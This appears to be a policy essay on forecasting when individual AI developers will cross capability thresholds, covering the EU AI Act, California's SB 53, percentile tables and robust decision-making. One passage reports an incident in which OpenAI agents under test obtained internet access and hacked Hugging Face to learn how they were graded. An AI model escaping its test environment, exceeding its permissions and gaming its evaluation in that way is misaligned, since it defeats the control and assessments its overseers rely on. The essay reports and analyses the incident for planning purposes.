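Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Developers can show how they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories divide each risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached.

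These estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and signatories must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind them. A developer can therefore already report its forecast range to European regulators, though it does not have to. Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment. They usually have to update the report on their most capable model at least every six months.

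A developer's forecast of when it will pass the next capability tier is more useful if it gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates, because a single date doesn't show how likely the developer is to get there early. For example, two developers that are both 14 points below the next tier and expect to gain 14 points a year could both report "about a year". But if their yearly standard deviations are 5.5 and 8.25 points, the first has about a 4 percent chance of being past the tier in six months and the second about 12 percent.

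Meta, the developer with the most erratic record, declined to sign the code in July 2025 but is still subject to the AI Act.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires large developers of such models to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. A developer that forecasts a wide range of future capabilities could reasonably choose to report more often.

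Neither compute threshold accounts for how widely a developer's future capabilities could range. Two developers that use the same number of operations fall under the same rules, even if one is repeating a proven method and the other is trying something new. California's threshold may also miss capable models, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan's December article on measuring model capabilities. Lawmakers can still use training compute to decide which companies must report, because a company can calculate it before a model exists, but it is a poor basis for deciding how often each company should report. The AI Act partly allows for the limits of a compute threshold, because the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

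### What a wide range would change

The next table applies the two calculations to three developers with the same central forecast. The first developer has the ordinary spread. The second has a spread one-fifth larger, roughly the increase that studies of ordinary companies would suggest after a forced change of chief executive. The third has the standard deviation of 8.25 used for Developer B, a figure that no measurement supports.

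| Yearly standard deviation | 5.5 | 6.6 | 8.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months until the next test, from 12 points below a threshold | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Months of extra progress to prepare for, if being unprepared costs nine times as much | 6.0 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Chance of finishing the year 8 or more points below the central forecast | 7% | 11% | 17% |

Testing is the easiest thing to adjust because a developer can add a short round of automated tests without redoing the full assessment. This also addresses Anthropic's worry about rushed work. Developers could keep running the full tests every six months and add quick ones after every large training run or change of method.

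Developers need to plan security furthest ahead, because security measures take months to install and nobody can recover a stolen model. Anthropic's 2024 plans included vetting software, limiting staff access to the model's parameters and requiring hardware keys for those who needed access. A developer that forecasts a wide range of capabilities should start the slow measures early and postpone those it can buy quickly, which costs less than doing everything at once.

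Required reports could include the range. A company that rates its risk "low" could also state how many points of progress would change the rating and how likely that is before the next report. Outsiders could later score that forecast, but they would still have trouble checking its basis because developers keep much of the evidence secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but readers cannot judge how wide a range the evidence would support.

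Regulators could direct more attention to the less predictable developers, as the group of five suggests. They should be careful about turning this into law, because there is no good evidence yet that any developer has a wider range than another, and heavier duties after a change of leadership would give companies a reason to hide disputes or avoid hiring outsiders. A regulator could instead apply the group's range to every developer and use signs of a wider range to decide which developers to call first.

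### When a developer falls short

The lower half of the range matters too. A developer that finishes 8 points below its central forecast is about seven months behind its plans, and its customers, its investors and any government that depends on it may need another option. This is a growing concern for infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. An electricity company that builds its control room around one developer's models should know how it would switch to another's.

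A disappointing year could also weaken safety work. Safety research and testing cost money, use chips and delay releases, so a company trying to catch up may be tempted to cut them. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. This is an informed opinion, since Benton worked on safety at Anthropic, but not a measurement. It also applies to all the leading developers, including those that are ahead.

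Amodei's argument suggests why a setback might be dangerous. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he writes that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. A company that believes this has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to cut corners when it falls behind. The same belief could instead make the company more careful if it thinks its reputation for safety wins customers.

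No study seems to compare developers' safety spending before and after weak results, and the available cases are ambiguous. Meta cut about 600 AI jobs six months after Llama 4, but the total doesn't show how many were in safety. Google trailed for much of 2026, yet it released Gemini 4 Argon first to a small group of cybersecurity partners. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety in 2026, according to Cotra, but they did so after misalignment incidents and while they were leading.

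Weak safeguards can matter even at a developer that is far from any dangerous threshold, because its capabilities can improve suddenly. Meta's best score rose by 19.5 points in one day in April 2026, after a year without progress. A developer that dismissed its safety staff during such a year would not have time to replace them before the next model arrived. Reporting duties should therefore continue when a developer drops out of the lead, and regulators could ask such developers to report how many people and what share of their computing power they assign to safety.

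### Can a wide range justify anything?

A planner who wants more precautions can always assume a wider range or greater possible harm. Sarma and colleagues accept that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any spending on safety if taken to extremes.

If being unprepared is nine times as bad as overpreparing, raising the standard deviation from 5.5 to 6.6 points adds about five weeks to the progress a planner should prepare for. Keeping the standard deviation at 5.5 and raising the ratio from 9 to 99, which means planning for the 99th percentile, adds almost five months. Anyone who argues for drastic measures because the range is wide is probably relying more on the assumed ratio than on the forecast, and should have to defend that ratio separately. The 99th percentile is also a very weak basis for policy when the record has only 20 yearly gains.

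A measured spread also makes it harder to defend a range that is too narrow. Past forecasters often gave such ranges, and a company that wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to do the same. Its competitors' records suggest a spread of 5 to 6 points, so a company that gave a narrower range would have to explain why its own next year should be more predictable.

Officials may also ignore the forecast. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials have historically made little use of forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether a given action would change that chance. AI models have passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone has dramatically changed policy.

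Sarma and colleagues propose forecasting the results of decisions. An official could ask for two ranges for DeepSeek's next score, one if the United States enforces its rules on overseas data centres and one if it doesn't. They also recommend agreeing in advance on signs that would prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. They warn against making the response automatic, because the meaning of a milestone depends on circumstances that no one can fully foresee. An unexpectedly high score should start a review with a deadline, and the reviewers should choose the response.

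### The frontier or the developer

For some decisions, it hardly matters which developer leads. Hospitals need protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks whether the attacker uses a model from OpenAI or Alibaba. A planner who only needs to know when a model capable of assisting such attacks will exist can forecast the frontier directly, usually with a narrower range.

The frontier includes only publicly known models, so it is a poor guide to accidents that happen before release. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents obtained internet access during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, consider this primarily a security failure and argue that known methods of control would have prevented it. Whether the next such model escapes depends on its developer's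 precautions, so a forecast for that developer is more useful than one for the frontier.

Governments also have different options for different developers. American officials can inspect a laboratory in San Francisco but not one in Hangzhou, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. If an open-weight developer has a 16 percent chance of crossing a threshold, the planner needs defences that work without the developer's cooperation. If a developer that controls access to its model has the same chance, the planner might instead seek an agreement about testing.

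### Planning without probabilities

Some analysts would rather not assign probabilities to events they understand so poorly. They can instead use robust decision-making, a method Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, to test a plan against many possible futures. They look for the conditions under which the plan fails, change it to reduce those failures, and test it again. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well in many futures rather than the best plan for the most likely one.

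The next table shows a small example that counts each month of unnecessary preparation as 1 unit of loss and each month of progress that nobody prepared for as 9 units.

| Prepared for | Progress as forecast | 3 months ahead | 7 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The central forecast only | 0 | 27 | 63 | 108 |
| 3 months ahead | 3 | 0 | 36 | 81 |
| 7 months ahead | 7 | 4 | 0 | 45 |
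| 12 months ahead | 12 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

A very cautious planner would choose the plan in the last row, which has the least bad worst case, without having to state any probabilities. But if the planner leaves out the last column as too far-fetched, the best plan is the one for 7 months, with a worst case of 7 units. The decision about which futures to include replaces a forecast, and it is harder to score afterwards.

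Robust decision-making handles this better than the simple worst-case rule because it can consider probabilities at the end. Preparing for 7 months instead of 3 costs 4 units more in the first two futures and saves 36 in the others. It is worthwhile if the last two futures together have more than a 10 percent chance, so the planner only needs to decide whether their chance is above or below that threshold. The chance of being at least 7 months ahead of the forecast is 9 percent with a standard deviation of 6 points and 16 percent with 8.25. A rough range may be enough for the decision even when no one trusts its exact width.

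Sarma and colleagues also look for actions that are useful across many futures, such as building technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. They contrast these with strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if dangerous capabilities arrive soon. A planner could take the broadly useful actions without any forecast and use the upper quantiles to decide when strict requirements are justified.

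Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put much more weight on what happens outside AI developers. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. For example, AI may speed up the search for drugs, but clinical trials will still take years unless institutions change how they test drugs. They consider resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence.

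If attackers and businesses need time to make use of new capabilities, a 10-point surprise from one developer matters less than the tables above imply. Resilience helps against a surprise from any developer, including one nobody thought to forecast. It helps less with harm that begins inside a developer and spreads before outsiders know the model exists.

Planners who focus on resilience still need to think about timing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to its uneven progress across fields. A health service that needs two years to replace vulnerable software has to judge now whether attackers might have much better tools before it finishes. It needs an upper quantile for cyber capability two years ahead, which the general index cannot provide.
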